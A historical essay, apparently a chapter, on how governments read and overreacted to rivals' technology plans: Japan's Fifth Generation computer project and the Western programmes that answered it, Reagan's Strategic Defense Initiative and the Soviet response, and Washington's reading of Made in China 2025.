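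Roland and Shiman attribute the programme to a combination of Kahn's view of the technology, Reagan's military build-up, the Japanese project, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. Feigenbaum claimed that his book had "a huge influence" because it won over congressional staff. It could plausibly have influenced the vote of December 1983, but it cannot have inspired Kahn's proposal, which he had written the year before. Without the Japanese project, Kahn would still have asked for money, and the Pentagon had plenty to give, though he might have received less or received it later.

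### The consortium and the European programmes

American companies also reacted. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalled that when he heard of the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming". Early in 1982, partly in response to Dertouzos, William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, brought eighteen industry leaders together in Florida. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research company that its members owned jointly. MCC opened in September 1983 and worked on chip packaging, software, computer architecture and computer-aided design. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget of nearly $70 million a year.

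Japan was a more direct cause of MCC than of Strategic Computing, and the consortium borrowed Japan's method of having rival firms share research. But its founders were also worried about losses that had nothing to do with the Fifth Generation. The Pentagon had already begun a programme to improve military chips in 1979, partly because Japanese competition had pushed commercial chips ahead of those in American weapons. In 1982 forty American firms founded another cooperative to pay for semiconductor research in universities.

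In Britain, the government set up a committee under John Alvey, an engineer at British Telecom, soon after British representatives returned from Tokyo. The Alvey Programme followed in 1983, with a budget that Garvey gives as $500 million, shared between the government and industry. Warren and Bibel name it among the results of the Japanese project, and Britain had no earlier plan on that scale for which the project could have been a pretext.

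The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, was the largest, at $1.5 billion over five years. Garvey writes that the size of the American budget inspired it. This is doubtful, because the article he cites for ESPRIT's budget appeared in November 1983, a month before Congress approved Strategic Computing. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had been drawing Europe's big electronics firms into talks about joint research since about 1980, because they were losing ground to the Americans and the Japanese. The Tokyo conference gave him a good argument for the joint research he was already promoting.

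| Programme | Budget | Who paid | Japan's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic Computing | $1 billion over ten years | Pentagon | Helped to sell a plan Kahn already had |
| MCC | $300 million over eight years | Member companies | Main cause, together with earlier losses in chips |
| Alvey | $500 million | British government and firms | Main cause |
| ESPRIT | $1.5 billion over five years | European Community and firms | Strengthened plans already in progress |

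Some reactions were friendlier. Warren distinguishes the programmes stimulated by the "perceived 'threat'" from research institutes in Sweden and Germany whose founders shared ICOT's scientific ideas and took up similar work. The report that frightened some foreign readers also attracted others, mostly logic programmers who knew in detail what it proposed.

### Was the alarm reasonable?

Garvey argues that Western readers misunderstood both the aims and the character of the Fifth Generation. The project was the first of Japan's post-war national computing projects to focus on basic research, and its plans included no commercial products. One of its main goals was to make computers easier to use in Japanese, a problem that hardly concerned American manufacturers. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) nevertheless credits the announcement with setting off an international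 AI race that lasted more than a decade.

There is good evidence that the project was open. MITI invited foreign institutes to take part, and ICOT held international conferences and hosted visiting researchers. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) describes working at the institute for a year from September 1987 on a grant from the American National Science Foundation. When the project ended, MITI gave its software away.

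But most of this evidence came too late for people who had to form a view in 1982 or 1983. They could see only a conference with foreign speakers and a ministry that promised to contribute to world science. Japan's critics could reasonably doubt the promise, because MITI had spent decades helping Japanese firms catch up with and then overtake foreign ones. Sharing basic research would not have prevented those firms from keeping the resulting products to themselves.

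ICOT's staffing also gave critics some support. Most of its researchers were young engineers on loan from Japanese companies, and they returned to those companies after about three years. Warren counted this transfer of experience to industry among the project's benefits for Japan, but an American manufacturer could have seen it as a danger.

Japan's record in other industries was the strongest reason for concern. Japan had taken much of the world market in cars, televisions and memory chips, and American officials feared that U.S. weapons might come to depend on Japanese components. An American paper on advanced computers from the mid-1980s, made available by the Nautilus Institute (2012), cites Japan's "past experience in other industries" as a reason to worry about the outcome. It also suggests that the Japanese might have done the world a service by drawing attention to the need for faster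 progress.

Given this record, it would have been right to expect strong competition from Japanese computer firms. The mistake was to expect it to come through the Fifth Generation project. The project was Japan's most visible plan and was described in the most dramatic language, but a research institute with about a hundred engineers was a much smaller threat than the companies already making memory chips by the million.

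Cooper and Kahn had formed a fairly accurate view of the project by visiting it, which nobody could have done at a Soviet missile base or weapons laboratory. Their knowledge made little difference in Washington, because the officials who knew the threat was exaggerated needed that threat to win their budget. Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, took the Japanese project more seriously than Cooper did, and so did many members of Congress.

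The alliance between the two countries kept the consequences mild. Neither government armed against the other, and Japan did not speed up its project in response to the American one. Yet American alarm about an ally's civilian research helped win funding for robot vehicles and computer assistants for pilots. Few people in the Reagan administration thought the government should direct industry, so military research was the easiest way to spend public money on computers. The White House enforced this limit on industrial policy in April 1990, when it removed Craig Fields as director of DARPA. He had used the agency's money to support an American firm that was talking to Japanese investors, and competitors had complained. Fields then became president of MCC.

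### What the projects achieved

ICOT met its main speed target. Bibel reported that ICOT's parallel machines reached 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of the planned range. They used fewer processors than planned, and the largest of the five models had 512, according to the Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum. The researchers also wrote an operating system of about 133,000 lines in the logic language KL1, which showed that such a language could manage a large parallel computer.

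Bibel judged the project an outstanding scientific success, and a second evaluator, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, ranked ICOT's work "on par with the best in the world". Such praise came largely from people who worked on logic programming, and Bibel admitted that sympathy for the project might have biased him. Even so, he put its economic impact up to 1992 at "probably close to zero". Warren complained that officials had run ten years of basic research like an industrial development project, with fixed phases and hardware to deliver, so researchers could not change direction when they learned something new.

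ICOT built experimental programs for understanding language, legal reasoning and proving theorems, but nothing like the conversing and translating assistants in the 1981 report. The specialised hardware also disappointed. By the time ICOT had designed and built a machine for one kind of programming language, ordinary computers had become fast enough to make up for being less suited to it. The free software was hard to use abroad because it needed ICOT's own machines, so in 1993 the institute began a two-year project to adapt it to ordinary ones.

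Strategic Computing had cost slightly more than $1 billion by June 1993 and had not achieved machine intelligence either. DARPA cancelled the pilot's assistant and the robot reconnaissance vehicle before either could do what the plan had promised. But researchers met or exceeded the plan's goals in speech recognition, and the army used a planning program called DART to organise transport for the Gulf War of 1991. The programme also helped to make computers with many processors practical. By the end DARPA had moved its support from machine intelligence to fast scientific computing, but it never plainly told Congress that the original goal had failed.

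The American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during these years. Roland and Shiman give some of the credit to Strategic Computing, along with MCC, Microsoft and the entertainment industry's work on computer graphics. They add that the Japanese had been pursuing the wrong approach anyway. MCC outlasted its founders' fear of the Fifth Generation and operated until 2000, but it never became the centre of the American industry.

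Alvey and ESPRIT taught European companies and universities to work together, and the European Community renewed ESPRIT until the late 1990s. Neither programme revived Europe's computer makers. In 1990 Fujitsu, which had worked with ICOT, used profits from conventional computers and electronics to buy control of ICL, the largest British computer company.

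## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1993

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Within four days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of spurring a race in strategic arms. Nobody in Washington had yet designed a defence against missiles or decided to build one. Over the next decade the United States spent about $30 billion on research under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called "Star Wars", and deployed nothing. The Soviet Union approved a large programme of its own, dropped most of it, and turned to cheaper ways of getting missiles past a shield. Soviet planners had sound reasons to dislike an American shield, but at first they took the plan more seriously than their own scientists thought they should.

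### What Reagan decided

Reagan noted in his *Diary Entry* (1983) that work on the speech had gone on for about 72 hours, until the deadline. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), 80 percent of the speech was about the rest of the military build-up, not missile defence.

Reagan introduced the new idea at the end of his speech, in a passage now available as *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983). On the ladder of documents, this passage was a vision. He ordered an effort "to define a long-term research and development program", but did not start one. He said the task might not be finished before the end of the century, and he promised to respect the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which tightly limited defences against long-range missiles. He also raised the main objection himself, saying that if a country paired defences with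 offensive weapons, others could see them "as fostering an aggressive policy, and no one wants that".

Two days later a White House directive ordered studies, which two groups of advisers carried out. James Fletcher, who as head of NASA had promised Nixon's officials that the space shuttle would create jobs, led more than fifty scientists and engineers in a study of the technology. The Department of Defense published their findings as *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984). The panel divided a missile's flight into four phases. In the first, the boost phase, the rocket burns brightly and is easy to see. The missile then releases its warheads and decoys, which coast through space and re-enter the atmosphere over their targets. The panel wanted weapons to attack the missile or its warheads in every phase.

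The panel's arithmetic looked encouraging. If each of three layers lets through 10 percent of what reaches it, the whole system lets through 0.1 percent. Out of 30,000 warheads, roughly the largest attack the panel considered, 30 would arrive. But the result is very sensitive to the quality of each layer, and if each lets through 30 percent, 810 warheads arrive. The calculation also assumes that a failure in one layer does not make the next one worse, which the panel knew was false. A single future missile might release tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so every missile that survived the boost phase would add enormously to the work of the later layers.

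The panel finished "with a sense of optimism", although it thought several of the hardest problems would need ten to twenty years of research. The software to run the battle would take about 10 million lines of code, and an enemy could attack any part of the system based in space. Interceptors would have to cost less than the warheads they destroyed, or the attacker could build more warheads. The panel concluded that nobody could make an informed decision on developing a full system before the end of the decade. It also expected an opponent to respond with the simplest countermeasure that would work, which is roughly what the Soviet Union later planned to do.

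The second group, outside experts under Fred Hoffman, studied policy. Hoffman's *Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security* (1983) warned that a nearly leakproof defence might take a very long time or prove unattainable in practice. It favoured "intermediate" systems that would protect some military targets sooner, because even a limited defence would leave Soviet planners unsure of destroying their targets. According to its preface, these views were not necessarily those of the Defense Department.

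On 6 January 1984, Reagan signed the White House directive *Strategic Defense Initiative*, which set up the programme. It required researchers to demonstrate the technology before the government could consider engineering design. Its declared aim was to enhance deterrence, which the Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* criticised as a dilution of Reagan's original goal. But the directive also required officials to keep open the option of deploying a limited defence early, in case the Soviet Union broke out of the ABM Treaty.

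In the secret order, Reagan asked for "low key" public statements. Three months later the Pentagon published the Fletcher panel's findings with a covering letter promising to pursue the initiative "with utmost vigor". Soviet readers could see this promise but not Reagan's request, although the same booklet included the panel's view that a decision was years away. In May 1985 the White House tried again to make its officials describe SDI precisely. Its directive *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) described SDI as research to find out "whether, and if so, how" defences could help.

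### The money

Soviet readers could also consult the public American budget. Congress gave the programme a great deal of money, but consistently less than presidents requested.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
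| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Total | 39.7 | 29.5 |

These figures come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. Congress appropriated about three-quarters of what the White House requested, and after 1988 the requests stopped growing for several years. The first budget also added less new money than it appeared to. Hamm and Hamm, two supporters of missile defence, pointed out in *Strategic Defense* (1984) that the 1985 request was only about $200 million above what the Pentagon had already planned to spend on such work.

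SDI's nearly $30 billion was some thirty times what the Pentagon spent on Strategic Computing. SDI went from a vision to a funded programme in about a year and a half, but no decision to deploy followed. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* records that in 1991 planners gave up the aim of stopping a massive Soviet attack and turned to defending against limited strikes. According to GAO, the Pentagon declared the "Star Wars era" over in May 1993 and renamed the organisation that ran the work.

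### How a defence can threaten

Reagan presented the shield as harmless because it would only stop missiles, but a shield too weak to stop a full attack may still stop a weakened one.

Suppose the Soviet Union has 10,000 warheads and the United States has a shield that can shoot down 900 before it runs out of interceptors. Suppose also that an American surprise attack could destroy 90 percent of those warheads on the ground.

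| Case | Soviet warheads launched | Shot down | Arriving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union strikes first | 10,000 | 900 | 9,100 |
| It retaliates, and there is no shield | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| It retaliates against the shield | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| It retaliates against the shield after making more of its force survive | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 |

The shield reduces a Soviet first strike by 9 percent, which would save almost nobody, but it reduces Soviet retaliation by 90 percent. A Soviet planner would conclude that the shield is useful mainly to a country that shoots first. As the last row shows, the Soviet Union could more than restore its retaliatory threat by hiding or hardening another thousand warheads, because every additional warhead gets through once the interceptors have run out. Washington would see this as a build-up, and a security dilemma would be under way.

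A hundred nuclear explosions would still be a worse catastrophe than any in American history, and it is hard to imagine a president attacking because of such a table. But military planners count the weapons that would survive a strike, and in a crisis the side that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early.

American analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, quotes an American intelligence estimate of the period that Moscow would have little confidence in its missile defences against a full attack, but would value them against a "degraded" American retaliation. Hoffman's panel thought that a one-sided Soviet deployment would have "disastrous consequences" for the West. Reagan's advisers therefore knew how a partial shield could threaten the other side, and Hoffman's panel wanted to build a partial shield first. It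 also recommended combining defences with more precise offensive weapons, a pairing that Reagan had said could look aggressive.

Plans to strengthen American offensive forces were already under way when Reagan gave his missile defence speech. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, National Security Policy, 1985–1988*, he had announced a modernisation of the strategic forces in October 1981, including the MX missile, a more capable submarine missile and a new bomber. New American missiles that could reach Soviet territory very quickly were also about to arrive in Europe. Soviet leaders saw these programmes and the speech as a single coordinated plan to upset the balance. Each part was real, but the coordination was largely imaginary, since the president's staff had put the missile defence passage together in a few days. This fits Jervis's observation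 that leaders see too much order in a rival's behaviour.

### The first Soviet reactions

Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers show that the government's public alarm in 1983 had little connection to its internal work. Andropov's government accused the United States of trying to deny the Soviet Union the ability to retaliate. In August it proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped its own tests of anti-satellite weapons, but both steps continued earlier Soviet efforts. The commission that oversaw the arms industry planned about twenty meetings for the third quarter of that year, and none dealt with anything connected to Reagan's speech. Military and political leaders had not yet grasped the size of the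 American programme, understandably, since it had not been decided.

Soviet scientists were sceptical from early on. The Soviet Union had spent much of the 1970s trying to build a laser that could destroy incoming warheads, and had closed the programme, Terra-3, in 1978 when the laser fell far short. Soon after the speech, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov chaired an official commission on beam weapons, which judged that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Velikhov and his colleagues also worked with American scientists on public reports that reached similar conclusions.

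The KGB was more alarmed. Slides by David Hoffman, the journalist who found the Kataev papers, include Kataev's explanation that the KGB was most afraid of underestimating a threat, "so they overestimated it" (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2011). An officer who missed a real American weapon would be in far more trouble than one who had warned of an imaginary one.

### The design bureaus' programmes

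Of all the parts of the Soviet state, the arms industry had the most to gain from taking SDI seriously. By the summer of 1985 it had put together a two-part package, which the leadership approved on 15 July. D-20 covered defences on the ground, including the system around Moscow, a mobile system to protect important sites, and Sambo, a scheme to throw metal rods at warheads just above a missile silo. SK-1000 covered space, including an anti-satellite laser called Skif, space mines, anti-satellite interceptors, and research on beam weapons.

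The Soviet programme closely matched the American one on paper, but Soviet leaders did not commit to deploying any of it. They asked for a technical base by 1995 in case a defence became necessary, which is close to what Reagan had asked for. Most of the projects were old. Skif dated from 1976, seven years before Reagan's speech. SK-1000 also included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite then under development, including the Mir space station and the Buran shuttle. Podvig thinks the industry bundled the projects together to get more reliable access to money. DARPA officials had used Japan's computer project in much the same way.

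At least one Soviet space weapon of the time was not a response to SDI. The leadership approved Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket to be launched from a fighter aircraft, in November 1984, two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon. Its designers made the old argument that the country needed whatever the Americans had, and did not mention SDI.

The new priorities did speed up Skif. Engineers had planned to fly a demonstration craft by the end of 1987. The July decision required them to launch in 1986, although no suitable laser existed and the craft would be little more than a mock-up. Over the next year they added a radar, a low-power laser for aiming, and targets for the craft to release and track in orbit. By the autumn of 1986 the craft was largely complete.

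### One word at Reykjavik

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, they came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks stalled over SDI. Gorbachev insisted that the Americans confine their research to the laboratory for at least ten years, because he feared that successful tests in space could lead to offensive weapons there.

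The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), the Soviet record, includes the final American offer. For ten years both countries would give up their right to withdraw from the ABM Treaty and would obey it strictly, while continuing the "research, development, and testing" that it permitted. Reagan's officials were arguing about what the treaty permitted, so the offer was a less certain concession than it sounded. A narrow interpretation ruled out many tests of new weapons in space that a broad one allowed. Adding the word "laboratory" would have settled the question in Moscow's favour, but the American wording left it open.

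The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media notes that Reagan believed Congress would not pay for a programme confined to the laboratory. His fear was reasonable, since the Fletcher panel had recommended visible demonstrations before 1990, one of them in space, partly to show progress. But both leaders gave up enormous cuts to their arsenals over tests for a system that neither the Fletcher panel nor Velikhov's commission expected to be working within the decade. Reagan had also offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev had no way to hold a future president to that offer.

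While Gorbachev was asking the Americans to keep their missile defense work in the laboratory, his own engineers had a spacecraft nearly ready to test the aiming of a laser weapon in orbit. The Americans did not know this. After the Reykjavik summit, the project became an embarrassment. In February 1987 officials cancelled the target-tracking experiment and everything else that might resemble a weapons test, and the Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the new Energiya rocket worked, but a software error in the spacecraft's guidance system kept the craft from reaching orbit. Podvig suspects that the failure spared Moscow a serious diplomatic setback. By September all work on the next craft had stopped.

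### Cheaper ways past the shield

Two days after Reykjavik the Politburo asked the military and the arms industry to speed up work on countermeasures. In 1987 the leadership approved the resulting programmes, which relied mostly on proven technology. Engineers could shorten the boost phase to give space weapons less time to fire. They could also spin a missile so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, coat it in heat-absorbing material, or add decoys and manoeuvring warheads. One study looked at fitting the large SS-18 missile with eight separate second stages, which would give the defence several targets early in the flight. Hoffman's slides also mention a plan to put 38 warheads on a single SS-18.

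These ideas were much cheaper than copying SDI. By Soviet estimates, the whole programme for attacking American satellites would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. Moscow relaxed because it now had an answer it could afford and no longer had to stop SDI before reducing its own missiles. At the Washington summit of December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet side effectively stopped making agreement depend on SDI.

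Most of the Soviet countermeasures were also never built. They were planned in case the United States left the ABM Treaty or refused to cut its forces, and it did neither at the time. The Kataev papers allow a rough comparison between what the Soviet Union started and what it finished.

| Project | Purpose | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skif | Laser in orbit, to attack satellites | One mock-up launched and lost, 1987 |
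| A-135 | Missile defence of Moscow | Trial service from December 1989 |
| Kontakt | Rocket fired at satellites from an aircraft | No flight test of the interceptor |
| Naryad-V | Ground-based interceptor for satellites at any altitude | One suborbital test, November 1990 |
| IS-MU | Improved version of an older satellite interceptor | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
| Albatros | Warhead that glides through the atmosphere to avoid interception | Two flights in 1990, revived in 2004 |
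| Changes to missiles against space weapons | Spinning, shorter boost, extra stages | None carried out |

The two systems that entered service, A-135 and IS-MU, were improvements on weapons the Soviet Union had wanted before 1983. Albatros was the Soviet project most clearly prompted by SDI. Its missile never got approval, but a replacement project led to the Topol-M, which Russia began to deploy in 1997. The Soviet Union responded to SDI by planning missiles that could beat the shield, although some American supporters had hoped a shield would persuade Moscow to stop investing in large missiles.

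### The lasers at Sary Shagan

American officials also misread Soviet laser technology. Throughout the mid-1980s the Pentagon told Congress and the allies that lasers at Sary Shagan, a missile defence test range in Kazakhstan, could damage satellites and might soon threaten warheads. These claims helped justify SDI, and according to Velikhov in *Reference note*, the British foreign secretary said they finally persuaded him to support British participation.

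Velikhov knew what was in the buildings, and on 7 February 1987 he proposed letting a few American scientists and journalists see it on a trip of about four hours. He thought that exposing one false claim could do Washington real political damage while it was using such claims to argue for leaving the ABM Treaty. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, partly supported the idea. The head of air defence opposed it, fearing that visitors would guess at future plans.

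The leadership rejected Velikhov's proposal within a week. Its reasons appear in the CPSU Central Committee's *About the proposal of comrade Y. P Velikhov* (1987), the party's formal decision, and in an undated background paper, the National Security Archive's *On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*. The two laser installations that the Americans talked about used parts from the early 1970s, and officials admitted that one looked like a museum piece. Visitors would conclude that the Soviet Union was either very backward or hiding its real work. They would also be able to see other defence equipment from the road. *On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov* also asked why the country should prove that it lacked the means to defeat SDI, and called this the key point. Exaggerated American fear of Soviet lasers had some value in Moscow, much as Khrushchev had found value in missiles he did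 not have.

Velikhov got his visit two years later. On 7 and 8 July 1989 a party of American scientists and congressmen toured Sary Shagan and a nuclear site in the Urals, in a trip arranged by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Cochran, Paine and von Hippel (1989), in *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym*, recorded what they found:

- a set of 19 ruby lasers with an average power of 5 watts each
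- a carbon dioxide laser of 20 kilowatts, of which only 1 or 2 reached the device that pointed the beam
- a control computer built with 1960s technology and fed with punch cards
- a huge, unfinished underground hall, begun around 1970 for a high-powered laser and then abandoned

Their hosts said the installation measured the distance to aircraft and satellites. It had followed aircraft at up to 60 or 70 kilometres, but had never managed to track a satellite continuously. In a Physics Today (1989) article that November, Velikhov described the vacant structures at the range as leftovers from earlier work on beam weapons, which is consistent with the empty hall.

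Visitors to a Soviet laser facility said its laser would have to be a thousand times more powerful to harm a satellite. Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989) quotes a Pentagon spokesman who said the visitors' videotape only confirmed the department's estimate, and the Pentagon did not change its position. That year it requested $94.5 million for anti-satellite work and cited the Soviet capability as a reason. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, called the tour a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger effort.

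Gaffney had a point, but it did not make the Pentagon's claim correct. The Central Committee's 1987 paper lists a third laser at the range, a gas laser of about 0.7 megawatts for use against aircraft, and mentions plans to build an experimental anti-satellite unit there by 1991. The visitors' notes describe neither. The Americans had picked the wrong building and greatly overstated what it could do, but they were right that the Soviet Union had been working on such weapons for years. They were also right to suspect that it had violated the ABM Treaty. The Reagan administration declared the violation in 1988, citing among other things a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted it the next year.

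In December 1989 ten Soviet scientists and negotiators toured an American laser site in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Visit TRW Lab for Precedent-Setting Briefing on SDI Work* (1989). Mutual visits on this scale would have been more useful in 1985, when both governments were deciding how much to spend.

### Did SDI end the Cold War?

Many of Reagan's admirers believe that SDI faced the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not afford, forcing concessions and finally collapse. The strongest evidence for this is how much Soviet leaders cared about SDI, which they made a central issue at two summits. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev gave up an extraordinary agreement because of it. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, argues in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that SDI played some role in the outcome. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an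 American research group that favours missile defence, adds that Reagan's refusal to trade SDI away did not prevent arms control, since treaties on intermediate-range and long-range missiles followed.

The claim about bankruptcy is the easier one to test, and the evidence is against it. For SDI to have bankrupted the Soviet Union, Moscow would have had to spend a great deal in response. The expensive items in its 1985 package, such as Buran and the Moscow defence, predated the speech and needed no extra commitment, and most of the rest never got beyond paper. Podvig warns that Soviet figures for military spending are very unreliable, so he judged the effort by what engineers built and flew, which was not much. In the records of the officials who ran the arms industry, shifting money to civilian needs became a prominent subject only in about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. David Hoffman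 thinks the cost might have been ruinous if Leonid Brezhnev had still been in power and had built a Soviet equivalent, but Gorbachev did not build one. Early in 1986 Gorbachev was already saying that the country must not impoverish itself further through defence spending.

Podvig finds no sign that Moscow ever considered trading missiles for limits on SDI. That is hard to reconcile with the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Moscow offered deep cuts on condition that the Americans accept such limits, and withdrew the offer when they refused. He argues that Soviet leaders wanted the cuts for their own sake and saw SDI as an obstacle to them. This explanation gets some support from 1987, when Gorbachev dropped the condition and signed the INF Treaty without winning limits on SDI. SDI had not brought the Soviet Union back to negotiations in 1984 either, though some American officials believed it had,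 because Soviet positions on the main issues had not changed since 1983.

Podvig goes further and calls SDI an impediment, because it held up agreement at Reykjavik and strengthened the Soviet officials and designers who wanted the arms race to continue. He is probably right about the designers, who could hardly have won approval for their July 1985 package so easily without an American programme to point to. His claim about Reykjavik is less certain, because it's doubtful that either government could have kept a promise to abolish all nuclear weapons in ten years.

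His evidence also has limits. One adviser's files on the arms industry are a good guide to budgets and test schedules but a poor one to Gorbachev's private worries. Reagan's programme may have strengthened Soviet leaders' feeling that their country was falling behind in electronics and computing, which may have made them readier for reform. A list of cancelled weapons could not show whether it did. But that feeling would have had many other sources by 1985, and Gorbachev responded to it by choosing to spend less on weapons instead of matching the Americans.

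## China's industrial and AI plans as read in Washington, 2015 to 2026

In May 2015 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to move Chinese factories from cheap goods to advanced ones. Three years later the United States announced a 25 percent tariff on about $50 billion of Chinese imports, chosen largely from the industries in the plan. Beijing then stopped using the name but kept most of the policy. Chinese firms went on to reach many of the targets, so American officials were broadly right about the plan, though they and their advisers sometimes treated forecasts as orders. American officials had weaker grounds for their view of China's 2017 AI plan, which many Americans came to see as the start of a race to build human-level AI.

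### How a Chinese plan works

The State Council issues its plans as notices to every provincial government and ministry. In the notice introducing *Made in China 2025* (2015), it told them to "implement it meticulously". The plan has no budget of its own, and other bodies have to carry it out. Ministries write guidance for the industries they oversee, and committees of experts draw up technical roadmaps. Provinces and cities offer land, cheap loans, tax breaks and state investment to companies that fit the plan's theme.

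Beijing steers local governments with rewards as well as orders. In November 2016 it issued a guideline that set up a special fund for the plan and told local governments to support related projects with money, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing no longer requires local governments to work on ‘Made in China’*. In 2017 and early 2018 it published lists of places it commended for their "outstanding achievement". Mayors could hope for this recognition if they built robot parks, but not if they decided that the country already had enough of them.

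The result was heavy spending and much waste. State investment through guidance funds, which buy stakes in companies, grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, commissioned by the US Chamber of Commerce, found that local governments had rushed into duplicate and inefficient projects.

This makes a Chinese plan hard to place on the ladder of documents, since the same text can be a funded programme in one province and a slogan in the next. Foreign analysts will underestimate the commitment if they look only at the central budget, and overestimate it if they add up every announced fund, because local governments often announce more than they raise. In a submission to American trade officials, ITIF (2017), a Washington technology policy think tank, described the strategy as backed by more than $330 billion, a figure that does not come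 from the State Council's text.

### Two documents under one name

The State Council's text contains a table of twelve indicators for 2020 and 2025. By 2025, for example, manufacturers were to spend 1.68 percent of their revenue on research and to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by 40 percent from the 2015 level. None of the twelve is a market share. The nearest thing to a target for replacing imports is in a separate box on basic industrial capabilities, under which China was to supply 40 percent of its own "core basic components and key basic materials" by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025.

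The State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower published the market shares that September in its *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015), usually called the Green Book. The committee was led by a vice premier and was only about a month old. It drew on 48 academics and more than 400 industry experts and set more than 250 targets.

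| Subject | State Council text, May 2015 | Advisory roadmap, September 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine tools | 64% of key factory processes under numerical control by 2025 | 80% of the Chinese market for high-end machines by 2025 |
| Mobile phones and other terminals | No market share | 80% of the Chinese market and 45% of the world market by 2025 |
| High-performance computers and servers | No market share | 80% of the Chinese market and 40% of the world market by 2025 |
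| Chips | No market share | Forecast: output equal to 49% of Chinese demand in 2020 and 75% in 2030 |

ITIF told the trade officials that "the Strategy" called for the 80 percent share of machine tools, but that figure came from the advisers. The cabinet's own target concerns how many factory processes use numerical control, whoever made the machines. IC Insights made a different error. Evertiq's *Without technology, China's 'MIC 2025' to fall short of its goals* reports that the firm's analysts applied the 40 and 70 percent targets for components and materials in general to chips, then judged them unrealistic. Chinese officials could also be imprecise about the numbers. Li Yizhong, a former industry minister, gave the 2025 target for key components as 75 percent, according to the South China Morning Post.

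The roadmap had far more official backing than an ordinary panel report, so the distinction matters less than it seems to. The cabinet's May text had ordered officials to draw up and release such roadmaps. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a study by the staff of a commission that advises the US Congress on China, notes that Beijing calls the roadmap non-binding. The study adds that most analysts treat it as semi-official because its targets are so specific and a vice premier endorsed it. *Challenges ahead of 'Made in China 2025'*, from the state broadcaster CGTN, describes the committee as a think tank, but its photograph of a press event for the roadmap shows the committee's director with a vice minister of industry.

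The cabinet also had a legal reason to keep the numbers out of its text. The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, reports that official documents avoided production targets because these could have breached China's commitments to the World Trade Organization. If so, readers abroad were right to look past the label. The roadmap contained part of a real policy in a form its sponsors could disown, unlike the Japanese committee report of 1981, which foreigners had overrated.

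The chip figures are an exception, because they were forecasts. The committee estimated that Chinese output would reach $85.1 billion in 2020 and Chinese demand $173.4 billion, which works out to 49 percent of demand met by Chinese output. The same chapter forecast that the industry's revenue would grow by more than 20 percent a year. Growth at that rate from the 2015 level of $48.3 billion would have brought output to about $120 billion, or 69 percent of demand. The two percentages may count different things, but nobody could have followed both as instructions. Blaugher and colleagues acknowledge that the committee set no explicit market-share targets for chips, but choose to call the forecasts goals anyway.

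### From a plan to a tariff

Few Americans noticed Made in China 2025 when it appeared. In *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?*, a study for the think tank MacroPolo, Chen counted more than 1,400 articles mentioning the plan in two official Chinese outlets between 2015 and 2017, and 17 in five American outlets up to the end of 2017. American coverage began to grow and turn critical after MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, published a study of the plan in December 2016. The European Chamber of Commerce then cited that study in one of the first major criticisms of the plan.

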